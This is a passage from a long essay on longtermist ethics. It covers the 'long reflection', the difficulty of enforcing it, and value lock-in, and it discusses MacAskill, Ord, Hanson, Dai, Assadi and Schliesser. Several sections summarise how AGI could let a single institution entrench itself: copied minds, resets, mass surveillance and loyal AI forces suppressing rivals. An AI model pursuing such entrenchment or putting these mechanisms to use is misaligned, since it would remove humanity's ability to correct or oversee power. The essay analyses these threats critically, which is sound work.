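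In a second interview that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, he suggested perhaps a million years. Most later figures are lower. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, quoted in MichaelA's (2020) collection of early statements, *Quotes about the long reflection*, proposed "perhaps tens of thousands of years" but left open whether humanity's situation called for such a period and how anyone would implement it. In *The Precipice* (2020) Ord wrote of centuries or more, and in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) MacAskill wrote of many centuries. Ord returned to the question in 2026, in comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai. He would ideally take thousands of years, and has calculated that humanity could wait at most some millions of years before losing an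 appreciable part of its future.

A million years is only a tenth of a percent of a billion, so the length of the long reflection hardly matters to the philosophical case for it. But the length is a serious problem for anyone who has to enforce the wait, since a million years is nearly two hundred times as long as states have existed.

The versions also differ on whether the wait comes before or after superintelligence. Ord says in the same comments that he pictured it coming before, and thinks MacAskill did too. MacAskill's interviews don't quite fit that. In 2018 he described people with vastly more intelligence at their disposal, and he told his second interviewer, Lucas Perry, that AI systems could do moral philosophy and supply arguments, while humans kept the final judgment or handed it over only gradually. He thought it would be reckless to just tell such systems to find out what is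 right and do it. An enforcer could use superintelligence to police the wait if it already exists, but otherwise the enforcer's main task would be to prevent it for thousands of years.

### Why wait at all

The argument for waiting is that some choices cannot be undone and nobody yet knows which of them are best, so humanity should find out before it makes them. Settling space is the usual example, because nobody can call back settlers who have left for distant galaxies. Ord's other examples in *The Precipice* are genetic changes to human biology and the freedom to take on a wide variety of new biological forms. He asks only that people be confident enough, rather than certain, about the broad shape of their goal before each step that could lock in much of the future.

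MacAskill uses history to support the claim of moral ignorance. Aristotle was brilliant and cared a great deal about ethics, yet he defended slavery as necessary for some people to live well. MacAskill infers that people today are probably making mistakes just as bad. He added on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, their descendants would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress.

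That example also counts somewhat against the long reflection. If the heirs of a Nazi victory would have mistaken their values for progress, the people at the end of a 10,000-year debate could make the same mistake about theirs. Ord is more hopeful because he thinks morality improved dramatically over the past three thousand years, even though few people were free to think about it and those few were often cut off from one another. He expects humanity to get there if it has enough time and doesn't get stuck along the way. MacAskill told Perry that if there is a correct moral view, he hopes well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would become more doubtful that a correct view exists, and would settle for a compromise, such as devoting part of civilization to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss.

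Lukas Gloor, whose essay MichaelA quotes at length, thinks longtermists make too much of the argument that humanity should survive and let wiser descendants decide what to do. If careful, modest and altruistic people end up in charge, Gloor says, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. The danger lies in all the cases where things go wrong before such people have control. He doesn't think a careful reflection is even the most likely outcome, and the argument for waiting, even if sound, gives no reason to expect one.

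MacAskill and Ord also disagree somewhat about which steps people would have to wait for permission to take. MacAskill wanted to commit only to changes that look good on nearly any moral view, and he counted higher intelligence among them. Ord's examples of steps that call for caution include genetic improvement, which is one obvious way to raise intelligence. Somebody would have to rule on cases like this, and everyone else would have to accept the ruling.

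### Two hundred actors

Suppose 200 independent actors, roughly the number of states today, each have a 1 percent chance per century of breaking the wait. The chance that none does in a given century is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. The table extends the calculation to longer waits. Its last column gives the risk per actor per century at which the wait would have a 50 percent chance of lasting.

| Length of the wait | Chance that nobody breaks it, at 1% per actor per century | Risk per actor per century that gives even odds |
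|---|---|---|
| 100 years | about 13% | 1 in 290 |
| 1,000 years | about 1 in 540 million | 1 in 2,900 |
| 10,000 years | practically nil | 1 in 29,000 |
| 1 million years | practically nil | 1 in 2.9 million |

Actual states do not decide independently. A strong taboo might hold all of them back at once, which would make the odds much better than these. But a breach by one would give the others a reason to follow, because whoever reaches a star first will probably keep it. The figure of 200 may also be too low, since companies and religious sects could leave as well if spacecraft became cheap enough over a thousand years.

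An enforcer that stopped 99 of every 100 attempts to break the wait would raise the chance of the wait lasting a thousand years from 1 in 540 million to about 82 percent. Reducing the number of actors to two blocs, each with the original 1 percent chance of breaking the wait, would have the same effect. Over 10,000 years, the two blocs' chance of keeping the wait would fall to 13 percent.

Even a single world government might not wait long enough. If it had a 1 percent chance per century of abandoning the wait, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of waiting 10,000 years, and almost no chance of waiting a million. To complete the longer waits, a singleton would have to be extraordinarily resistant to changing policy, and that resistance is also what makes a bad singleton frightening.

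### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, the economist whose model of a race for space worried Bostrom, thinks the long reflection is a terrible idea. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) starts by arguing that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices, along with people's expectations and desires, become aligned across people and over time. Within a few decades they add up to changes that could be reversed in principle, but only at enormous cost. The spread of cars is an example, though not his. Nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, and rebuilding every city around something else would now be ruinously expensive.

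To prevent irreversible change, an authority would have to hold back the ordinary drift of society for centuries or longer, not just watch a few laboratories and launch sites. Hanson says this would take global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing nuclear war, asteroid impacts or pandemics, which are exceptional and localized by comparison. He writes that coordination on that scale "really would deserve the name 'world government'".

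Hanson argues that such an authority, by allowing only the changes that philosophical discussion required, would already have altered society enormously, including people's attitudes to change. They would grow used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to see it as proper, even ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, any small group could prevent it, and the regime might continue forever. Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas, for a limited time, before some especially important decision. Anything more seems to him inconsistent with the world as we know it, and he guesses that the idea's supporters don't talk enough to social scientists.

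Hanson also quotes an earlier critic, Felix Stocker, who expected a long reflection to need a global government or hegemon, with authoritarian institutions to stop people from acting in their own rational self-interest. Stocker doubted that anyone could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. He also wondered why humanity would ever want to stop if it could keep up a joint philosophy project for 10,000 years.

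The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Long reflection* raises a further objection about the order of events. Removing nearly all existential risk will almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and human enhancement, but these are the decisions that people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected. The objection is strongest for governance, since a constitution designed to last 3,000 centuries is about as permanent as a political decision can be. Ord may have anticipated this. In *The Precipice* he describes existential security and the long reflection together as designing a constitution for humanity, which suggests that the work would continue during the reflection. This weakens the objection, provided later generations can actually change the early version.

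Hanson returned to the subject in 2022 in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill describes the long reflection as a lively period of free speech and much cultural and political experimentation. To keep any one culture from overwhelming the others, he suggests international norms or laws that would stop any single country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to promote reflection and limit competition between nations could itself fix the world's values, a risk he says MacAskill doesn't consider. The population rule illustrates the problem, because a body that could limit how many citizens India and China have would already be more powerful than either country. Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has had much to do with how values changed in the past.

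### What Ord and MacAskill can say in reply

Ord thinks Hanson is attacking a straw man. In his 2026 comments he says that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until it is proven safe or until the reflection is over. Only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or spreading throughout the galaxy, would have to wait. Humanity would delay each one until it was sure the risk was low, had found a safer version, or had concluded that the risk was unavoidable. It could then adopt them one at a time. In the meantime it could develop many narrower and safer tools, which Ord compares to Wikipedia and theorem-proving software.

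He also doesn't want a formal structure for the discussion. Moral progress over the past three thousand years had no such structure and came about messily through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion. Formalizing the process could make it more likely to get stuck.

This seems the right reading of *The Precipice*, where the caution applies to bold steps that could lock in much of humanity's future. Hanson's reading fits MacAskill's first interview better, since a civilization that for tens of thousands of years does "not really do anything" about settling the stars or building itself in one particular way does sound rather static. The narrower version needs a much smaller authority, which could leave cars, fashions and constitutions alone and watch only for a short list of things.

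But Hanson's point about drift still partly applies to the narrower version, because ordinary changes can also close off options over a thousand years, even if nobody takes a radical step. The narrower version also still needs an authority to enforce the wait, because a state that built superintelligence in the third century would end the wait for everyone, however informal the discussion was. Hanson already accepts slowing a few areas for a limited time, so he and Ord mostly disagree about how long to wait, though the difference is thousands of years.

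Ord had given a different sort of answer in a 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that a worldwide conversation about the future might turn out as tribal as politics is now. Ord agreed that there would be fights, and that present political discourse falls far short of his aim of reaching a conclusion that people would still accept in a thousand years. He also allowed that some disagreements may be intractable, especially if ethics turns out to depend on what people happen to like. But he said the long reflection is meant to achieve the best outcome possible within the constraints, which may be a compromise.

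He also pointed out that moral philosophers, authors and public intellectuals have already begun the discussion, and that nobody is fighting fiercely over it yet. People may start to fight once they realize they could put their ideas into practice. Before then, there will probably be a quieter period in which they can talk carefully.

These are good replies to the worry that the debate would go badly, but they help less with enforcement. A compromise reached early, while nothing is at stake, is easy to accept. It will come under strain when some group becomes able to leave and finds that it could take more than the compromise gives it. Aiming for the best compromise instead of moral truth makes a good result more likely, but someone still has to stop those who dislike the compromise from leaving before it is settled.

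Ord's answers also imply that whether Hanson's endless regime counts as an existential catastrophe may depend on why it never ends. Ord told Koehler that if civilization stayed on a bad path for millions of years when it could have turned back at any time, he would call that a failure to achieve its potential rather than an existential catastrophe, because there would be no moment at which the potential was lost. On this view, a reflection that goes on forever because a minority holds a veto is arguably a lock-in, and so a catastrophe, while one that goes on forever because everybody has come to like it is only a failure, even though humanity loses the same future in both cases.

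MacAskill's position softened slightly between 2018 and 2022. *What We Owe the Future* introduces the long reflection with the words "as an ideal", and treats it as something to aim for. This allows that the world may get only part of the way, without predicting that the long reflection won't happen, and leaves mostly open how much a partial version would be worth. For some purposes it would be worth a good deal, since fifty more years of argument before the first interstellar launch are better than none. But if 199 states wait and one doesn't, that state's values may spread across the galaxy, so a partial version might be worth very little for other purposes.

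### Could the wait hold without a singleton?

Assadi's three checks on competition (world government, strong coordination and strong defense) might also enforce the wait. Competition has already changed how humanity lives, by spreading farming. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than foragers, and probably few people would have chosen the change for humanity if they could. Assadi notes that to avoid a future like that, people need both coordination and extensive knowledge of the long-run effects of their actions. The long reflection is a plan for acquiring that knowledge which largely takes coordination for granted.

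A world government is the most obvious way to enforce the wait, because it could use its monopoly on force to stop a launch. Assadi points out that even one that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth has left. A million years would be enough for the longest reflection MacAskill suggested. But if the government dissolved when the reflection ended, competition would resume before anyone had acted on the conclusions. The power that enforces the wait, or something like it, would have to survive into the next phase, which makes it harder to see as a temporary guardian.

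Strong multilateral coordination is the most attractive alternative. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licenses, divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each day every boat moved one spot along. The fishers monitored and enforced all of this themselves. Countries with very different governments have also adopted similar rules on human cloning without a world authority making them.

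Breaking these arrangements brings a fairly small reward. An Alanya fisher who cheats gets an extra day's catch and has to face the other fishers the next morning. The temptation to break a long reflection would be much greater, because the first group to leave for the stars could gain a galaxy and never have to face the people it left behind.

Game theorists call part of this difficulty a commitment problem, meaning that the parties to a bargain cannot bind their future selves to keep it. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60 percent of the disputed resources. But that share would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

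When he talked to Perry, MacAskill considered splitting the universe into ten billion shares, perhaps a thousand galaxies for each person now alive, and letting people trade from there. He wasn't sure this was the best process, because most people might miss the correct moral view, if there is one. The division has some appeal as a way to get people to wait, since nobody needs to rush for a share that is already theirs. But they have reason to wait only if someone can protect the shares from anyone who leaves early. MacAskill acknowledged questions about whether anyone could enforce the division into the future, and said only that there were some arguments that they could.

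Several mechanisms might make promises more binding. Jon Hovi and his collaborators have proposed that countries signing environmental treaties deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke the rules. A deposit on Earth would do little to deter settlers who never intended to come back. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement automatically. The rivals would have to trust the machines, though, and a 2015 programming contest on a disarmament scenario shows how hard such trust could be to establish. Contestants had to write innocent-looking inspection software that cheated. The winner's program passed its tests and then accepted objects containing very little fissile material as real warheads. If treaty bots reliably stopped every launch by every actor for a thousand years, they would be a singleton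 under Bostrom's definition.

Coordination would be much easier if people's values converged, and Assadi gives several reasons why they might. For example, many moral disagreements may be about facts, or people may come to agree on moral truths as they have on physics. But the long reflection can't rely on convergence at the start, because convergence is what it is supposed to produce. The wait would therefore be hardest to maintain in the early centuries, when people still disagree about nearly everything, and would get easier as their values converged.

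A strong defensive advantage would help less with enforcing the wait than with Assadi's original problem. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them by sea. Similarly, a society with excellent defenses could go on reflecting for as long as it liked, whatever its neighbors did. But its defenses would not stop a neighbor from settling the rest of the galaxy in the meantime. Strong defenses could even make the wait harder to enforce, because a society that broke it would have them too.

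Assadi uses the three conditions to set a minimum on the chance of a future that competition chooses. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Suppose someone puts these at 70, 60 and 50 percent, which multiply to 21 percent. Defense does not keep anyone else from leaving, so the last factor drops out for the long reflection, and the chance that the wait fails is at least 42 percent. These numbers are invented, but the second figure would be higher than the first with any others, so long as defense has some chance of being strong. Assadi cautions that the line between strong coordination and world government is blurry, and isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation in the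 1780s. For the wait, the name matters less than whether the arrangement could stop a member that changed its mind or an outsider that never joined.

### Dai's long self-correction

Dai thinks the phrase "long reflection" makes the problem sound too easy, as if people had only lacked the time to think. He proposes a "long self-correction" instead, because he thinks humans are not yet safe builders or overseers of very powerful technology. In his view, they are bad at philosophy and don't realize how bad, care a great deal about status, and are easy to manipulate. Correcting these flaws will take a long time and may fail. Dai's hope rests on the slow and rather mysterious progress people have made so far, and on nobody getting the power to derail it permanently.

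Ord regards the two proposals as parts of the same thing, but he and Dai disagree about the order. Ord would make humanity secure first and reflect afterward. Dai replies that until people have corrected most of their flaws, nothing can guarantee that the reflection won't go wrong or that they won't end it early out of overconfidence, so full security can only come late. Ord still prefers his own order, and expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. If Dai is right, the enforcer is a problem from the beginning, because the people who run it will have the same flaws as everyone else. Dai also requires that nobody have the power to derail progress, which would rule out many possible enforcers as well as many of the people they were meant to stop.

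### Who could end it

The wait has to bind everyone, including those who never agreed to it, at least for the few irreversible steps. It also has to keep any actor from becoming strong enough to take those steps against the will of the rest. These are Bostrom's two powers, applied to a narrower domain than he had in mind. This leaves open how many people would hold them. Even if ten billion people took part in the debate, they wouldn't necessarily control whoever guards the launch sites.

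MacAskill's version of the long reflection still implicitly depends on global coordination, because a single capable actor could defeat its aim. In 2018 he hoped that people with different values would all support the plan, but he did not say what should happen to those who didn't. In 2022 he came closer to naming an authority by discussing limits on population, but he did not say who would impose them. He later proposed the wider idea of "viatopia", which covers the long reflection and other good intermediate states.

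Ord comes closer to reframing the singleton. He wants the "bare minimum" of internationally binding constraints needed for existential security, which would keep actors in one or two countries from jeopardizing humanity's future. A premature step that locked in a bad future would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, so the same constraints could cover it. But he doesn't say they would, and in his 2026 comments he discusses only what "we" would delay. He too implicitly retains the singleton for the wait itself.

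Both of them intend the arrangement to end. Ord says the reflection should last as long as it needs to, which leaves open who decides that it has lasted long enough. If a bare majority can end it, one impatient generation in a thousand years is enough to start settling space, whereas requiring near-unanimity would let a small minority who prefer to keep debating hold everyone else back.

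## Value lock-in: why a single world order became the danger

Whoever enforced a long reflection would hold power over everyone for centuries. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill treats such power as one of the main dangers ahead. Bostrom had also feared a permanent bad regime, but his case for a singleton began with the problems that arise when nobody is in charge. MacAskill worries more that, under a single authority, one set of values might become permanent before anyone knows whether it deserves to.

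### When values stop changing

In a passage quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill defines value lock-in as an event that makes one value system, or one group of them, last for a very long time. Unlike extinction, it allows civilization to continue, perhaps with more people than ever. *Short summary of What We Owe The Future* also distinguishes it from permanent collapse and from stagnation, in which technology stops improving. People in a locked-in society might keep inventing things for a million years without reconsidering the purpose of their inventions, whereas a stagnant society's ethical views can still change.

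MacAskill writes that "the values you or I endorse are probably far from the best ones," a line that the free-market think tank AIER highlights. If he is right, locking in today's values would lock in serious mistakes. The end notes to *What We Owe The Future* refer readers to Ord's discussion of lock-in as a type of existential catastrophe.

Values can also last a long time without being locked in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which MacAskill's book cites in a 2022 version, defines lock-in by probability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run future was uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes is at all likely afterward. In *global value lock-in*, every powerful actor ends up with values from a much-reduced set and is very unlikely ever to leave it. To count, this state must last for at least millions of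 years. A 2,000-year-old religion is not locked in if a very well-informed observer would still give it a fair chance of fading.

They prefer this to Ord's definition, on which key aspects of a civilization become "almost impossible to change", because his depends on who might make the change. Suppose a government builds a billion AI officials who want its constitution to stay as it is. The officials could easily change it but never will, so whether change is possible depends on whether we include them among those who could make it. The probabilistic definition avoids that problem, but it puts a rash founder's plan in the same category as the settled view of a society that has reflected for a very long time and would still listen to a new argument.

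An institution can also be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. A constitution that guaranteed elections for a million years would lock in the elections and leave their results open.

### How the Hundred Schools ended

MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes until it cools. One of his examples in *What We Owe the Future* is the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China that began around the sixth century BC. He describes four of the rival schools. Confucians taught self-cultivation and obedience to parents and rulers. Legalists thought people were innately selfish and wanted heavy punishments, a rich government and a strong army. Daoists thought rigid social norms were foolish and favored spontaneous action. Mohists condemned luxury and nepotism, and some of them formed paramilitary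 groups to defend weaker cities.

In 221 BC the state of Qin, whose rulers followed Legalist ideas, finished conquering its rivals. It then burned books and executed scholars. MacAskill cautions in his notes that the most popular account comes from Sima Qian, a historian of the next dynasty who had reason to make the Qin look bad. Modern historians accept that the burnings and killings happened, but not that the Qin wiped out Confucian influence. The dynasty collapsed after about fifteen years.

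Confucianism did not win immediately under the Han, the next dynasty. The early Han court mixed Daoist beliefs and Legalist policies with Confucian ritual. When a Confucian named Yuan Gu told the empress dowager that a Daoist classic was the saying of a menial, he was reportedly locked in a pigpen and made to fight a boar. Emperor Wu is traditionally credited with making Confucianism the state doctrine, but MacAskill follows the historian Liang Cai, who counted only six Confucian officials in Wu's half-century reign. Twelve Confucians reached leading positions in the twenty-five years of Emperor Xuan, and Cai argues that they then rewrote history to place their success in Wu's reign. Confucianism went on to dominate public life for over a thousand years, although Daoism and Buddhism survived in private religion.

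This is better evidence for persistence than for lock-in. The violent attempt to fix one doctrine failed within a generation, and the successful one was so gradual that historians disagree about when it happened. But both took place under a single empire. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, points out that the Hundred Schools flourished during what is also called the Warring States period, and that Renaissance Italy also combined constant war with intellectual fertility. He infers that the absence of empire helps many values to coexist, though he doesn't think their coexistence requires permanent war. He complains that MacAskill mentions institutional design only in passing and doesn't ask which institutions prevent empires.

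MacAskill thinks the present is a global version of the Hundred Schools, in which several moral worldviews compete and none has yet won. Schliesser finds this hard to square with passages elsewhere in the book, where MacAskill writes of "homogeneity" and a "single global culture". The two claims are compatible if the world's cultures are converging but still differ, although that would mean the process of lock-in has already begun.

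### How AGI could make an order last

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, governments have usually lost control of their values in one of four ways. Foreign powers intervene, as they did to end Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders die and their successors want something else. New technologies favor new values, as farming favored hierarchy. Or the people rebel, often with the help of soldiers who were supposed to stop them. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all four threats. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

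An institution would begin by preserving its goals. Writing does this poorly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders.

Storing multiple copies keeps the record accurate. If each copy of one bit of data has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about once in 3,400 cases. The error rate falls to about one in 100,000 with five copies and about one in 2 billion with eleven. Regularly comparing and repairing the copies would keep errors from accumulating. An earthquake could destroy many copies in one place, so the institution would also spread them around the world.

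Even with an accurate record, the systems that act on it have to keep learning, and learning might change their goals. The institution could guard against this by checking minds against one another. For an important decision, it would start up fresh copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. It would often reset its working systems to a tested state, and less-exposed copies would supervise the rest. If some argument kept unsettling the copies, the institution could forbid anyone to pursue it. In the extreme case, it would halt philosophical progress altogether.

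The institution must also withstand its enemies. The assumption is that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everybody else, and use them to stop others from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power of similar strength or leaving to settle unoccupied parts of space.

Even constant individual surveillance might be affordable. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, or roughly $88,000 a year for each person watched. At the historical rates cited in the study, the price of computation falls a hundredfold in eight to twenty-six years, which would bring the cost below $900 a year per person. The study suggests that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

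Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that this is feasible, and say little about whether anyone would want it. They think the arguments about preserving information and defeating rivals are solid, but are less sure that the AI systems' goals would stay fixed. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, barring interference from aliens.

Hanson doubts much of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he separates two processes that he thinks MacAskill conflates. An immortal power might take over the world and impose its values, or competition among many actors might slowly select the fittest values. He argues that immortality alone would produce neither a takeover nor stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and software can be copied forever but still rots. He thinks the takeover could happen only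 if a single AI improved itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, and he is skeptical of that scenario. He also expects any power that dominates Earth to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

The resets and checks answer the point about software fairly well, since software rots mainly because the world around it changes and people keep modifying it. Nations change partly because each generation has to persuade the next, which an institution staffed by copies would not have to do. The aliens matter little if a lock-in of a few million years is already bad enough. Hanson's doubt about the takeover is harder to answer, because *AGI and Lock-in* assumes dominance without showing how anyone would gain it.

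The study describes one route, in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Schliesser replies that this presupposes something close to world peace, which he calls utopian. This is a fair objection to the forecast, but agreement isn't the only route. MacAskill regards conquest as the most dramatic way for one value system to become dominant, and perhaps the most likely.

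Schliesser also denies that technology naturally makes values more uniform, since writing produced an explosion of different ideas. *AGI and Lock-in* is consistent with that, because AGI could preserve almost any values, including those of a thousand rival sects. Values become uniform because one institution has beaten or absorbed the others.

### A singleton that cannot change its mind

That institution has both powers in Bostrom's definition. It can prevent threats to its supremacy from inside and outside, and it controls whatever features of its domain it needs to. Finnveden and his co-authors call it "singleton-like". According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel had earlier defined lock-in in Bostrom's terms, as the state of a world with an AGI singleton whose values do not change.

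*AGI and Lock-in* adds stable values to the idea of a singleton. A singleton could be a world republic that reversed its policies at every election, whereas the paper's dominant institution keeps its original goal and acts to protect its own dominance. Bostrom had noted that good enough security technology might make a singleton "perpetually stable", and the paper largely describes how that could happen. One person or many could still rule the institution, since its founder could instruct its AI systems to obey a dictator or to carry out whatever the voters chose.

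Lock-in might happen without a singleton. The study suggests that values could settle by default once people stopped dying, all the important technologies existed and no set of values had a competitive edge. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners might keep them indefinitely. *AGI and Lock-in* also counts it as lock-in if independent groups send settlers in so many directions that global coordination becomes permanently impossible. Preventing a single world order therefore does not guarantee an open future, and it might permanently leave the world without an authority that could correct mistakes.

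### Keeping the world exploratory

MacAskill's alternative to lock-in is a "morally exploratory world", a society arranged so that better moral views can be found and win out over time. People would keep their options open as far as possible and avoid even small-scale lock-ins. They would try out different political systems, for instance in charter cities, whose laws can differ from those of the surrounding country. Free speech would let better ideas spread. Fairly free migration would let people leave bad societies for better ones, and their choices would give some evidence of which societies were better.

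Reason's review gives the establishment of a world government as an example of value lock-in, alongside a dominating AGI that follows fixed rules, and says that MacAskill also worries about the norms the first settlers might set in space. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, still lists "a permanent world government or global governing institution" among the things that could become locked in. Even a government that was not cruel would worry MacAskill, because if the whole world shared one value system, much of the pressure to change it would disappear.

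Bostrom wanted a singleton because it would have no competitors, and he feared that competition would wear away consciousness, play and friendship. MacAskill shares some of that fear. He points out that fast growth or high fertility does not make a society morally superior, and that if nobody intervened, the ideologies that led to the greatest military power would suppress the rest. He would like cultures to compete through argument, empathy and migration, but not through conquest or sheer numbers, so somebody has to keep the competition within those limits.

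The limits can also conflict with each other. If the most attractive society drew enough migrants to reach the population limit MacAskill suggests, it would have to close its borders, and people could no longer show their preference for it by moving there.

Reason's reviewer sees little difficulty in this and thinks the exploratory world resembles the liberalism of the past two centuries. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, is more critical and argues that wanting a "plurality of values" is different from accepting that people disagree deeply and will go on disagreeing. Accepting lasting disagreement would mean tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious people as well as adventurous ones. He also objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's legislator without anyone's consent. People who feel implicated in ends they find repugnant, such as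 human enhancement, are likely to resist.

MacAskill could reply that he is only trying to persuade people, and that every generation shapes the values of the next without asking permission. This reply works well for free speech and charter cities, which an unwilling community can ignore, but less well for rules that the community would have to obey.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill recognizes that an exploratory world needs some rules of this kind. He calls this the "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He concludes that "an entirely laissez-faire approach would not be possible".

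*AGI and Lock-in* contains an argument that makes the paradox hard to escape. Suppose that a world with no permanent order has a 1 percent chance per century of falling into one. Its chance of still being open after 100,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. To stay open that long, the world must stabilize something that keeps lock-in very unlikely, or it will eventually lock itself in by accident.

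The natural solution is to lock in procedures and leave moral questions open. The rules might forbid abolishing elections, stopping people from leaving, or building a power that nobody else could ever remove. These rules prescribe less than a state religion does, but they are not neutral. A community that thinks it gravely wrong to let children hear about other ways of life could not accept a strong right to leave, and would see the procedure itself as someone else's moral code.

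It may also be difficult to keep lock-in limited. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an institution could become more stable by degrees, securing itself at first for a few decades and later for a few centuries. Once it had set up central enforcement and a way to check its AI systems, further stability might take little extra effort. The order might become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. An agency created to keep the future open could become the dominant institution in this way, without a coup and with good intentions throughout.

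### A closed region that keeps growing

Suppose one region, with a tenth of the world's output, adopts a strict creed. The region forbids emigration, blocks foreign ideas and hands its government to AI systems built to preserve the creed. It invades nobody. Its economy grows by 10 percent a year and everyone else's by 3 percent. After about 33 years it produces half of the world's output, and after about 67 years it produces nine-tenths.

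The region might grow even faster if it reached space first. *How to make the future better* mentions that a country that seized resources elsewhere in the solar system might get a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on Earth. Such a country could outgrow and dominate the others without military action.

The others could tolerate the region. If it stayed small, this would be the right choice, at least as far as lock-in is concerned, because a closed community that leaves its neighbors alone locks in only its own values. An exploratory world that could not tolerate such a community would confirm Schliesser's suspicions. (Whether outsiders should help the people who want to leave is a separate and painful question.) But this region is growing. At some point in those 67 years the others will no longer be able to stop it, and until then they will have seen only a peaceful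 country with a successful economy.

Strong defenses would let the others keep experimenting at home, which would prevent *global* value lock-in. But, as with the long reflection, defenses would not stop the region from taking most of what lies beyond the others' borders. Those still experimenting would be left with a small area within an order set by someone else.

If the others decide to stop the region, they need to act early, while the evidence is still weak. They might demand inspections of its AI systems, limit what it can claim in space or insist that it let people leave. The region will refuse, since its creed forbids all three. A coalition that can force it to comply can probably force anyone to. If the coalition also prevents new rivals of this kind from arising, it has both of Bostrom's powers, at least on this one matter. It cannot disband after it wins, because another region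 could try the same thing a century later.

Hanson's warning that a central power might itself fix the world's values applies to the coalition. He thinks many people who want to regulate competition believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. Having stopped one creed for being closed and expansionist, the coalition's members would certainly be tempted to find the next one closed or expansionist enough to stop as well. But if they do nothing, the order that wins is one whose rulers have openly promised never to change it. Stopping the region is the better gamble if the coalition acts only against expansion and its members can remove the coalition's leaders, but a bad one if the coalition also judges creeds.

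AGI might make the narrower kind of coalition easier to build. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals who distrust one another could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, and it gives a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction as one example of a goal such systems could preserve. A ban on power that no one can remove would be much harder to write, because the enforcer would have to exempt itself.

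### Who could promise that nobody will win

If lock-in is going to happen anyway, MacAskill wants open-minded and exploratory values to be the ones locked in, but he writes that "transparently removing the risk of value lock-in altogether is even better". Flawed values could then never become permanently entrenched. And if everyone could be sure that nobody would lock in their values, nobody would need to race to do it first by cutting corners on AI safety or using force.

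The second benefit depends on governments believing the assurance. A government that suspects its rival of secretly building a dominant institution has a strong reason to build one too, whatever agreements both have signed. The race ends only if someone can inspect the rival and stop it. Schliesser remarks in a note that MacAskill is in effect describing a state of nature, the condition philosophers traditionally imagined before government existed, for which their usual remedy was a sovereign.

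*What We Owe the Future* implicitly retains the singleton. MacAskill rejects a permanent world government with general authority, and his proposals for free speech, migration and charter cities do not need one. Those positions alone would be a retreat from the singleton. But he also aims to remove the risk of lock-in, and a single capable actor that stayed out could defeat that aim. He does not rely on defensive technology to make such an actor harmless, and he does not name an enforcer even for his population limit.

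In the lock-in paradox he comes close to reframing the problem, since he concedes that some institutions must be permanent. He leaves out that one of them would have to be strong enough to stop the most powerful country in the world. It could have few rules, and voters might choose the people who run it. But if voters could also repeal the rule against permanent power, a majority devoted to one creed could lock in its values by winning a single election. If they could not, the people who wrote the rule would have settled that question for everyone who came after them.

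## Better futures: dispersed power, moral trade and temporary institutions

MacAskill's lock-in paradox was an argument for a few permanent rules, but it left open who would enforce them. He returned to the subject in August 2025 in a series of essays for Forethought, the research group where he now works, and wrote two of them with Fin Moorhouse. The essays start from a different worry, that humanity might survive, grow rich and still waste most of what it could have achieved. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the likeliest remedy is for many people with different values to hold power and bargain with one another. This is nearly the opposite of concentrating power in one agency, but someone still has to enforce the bargains.

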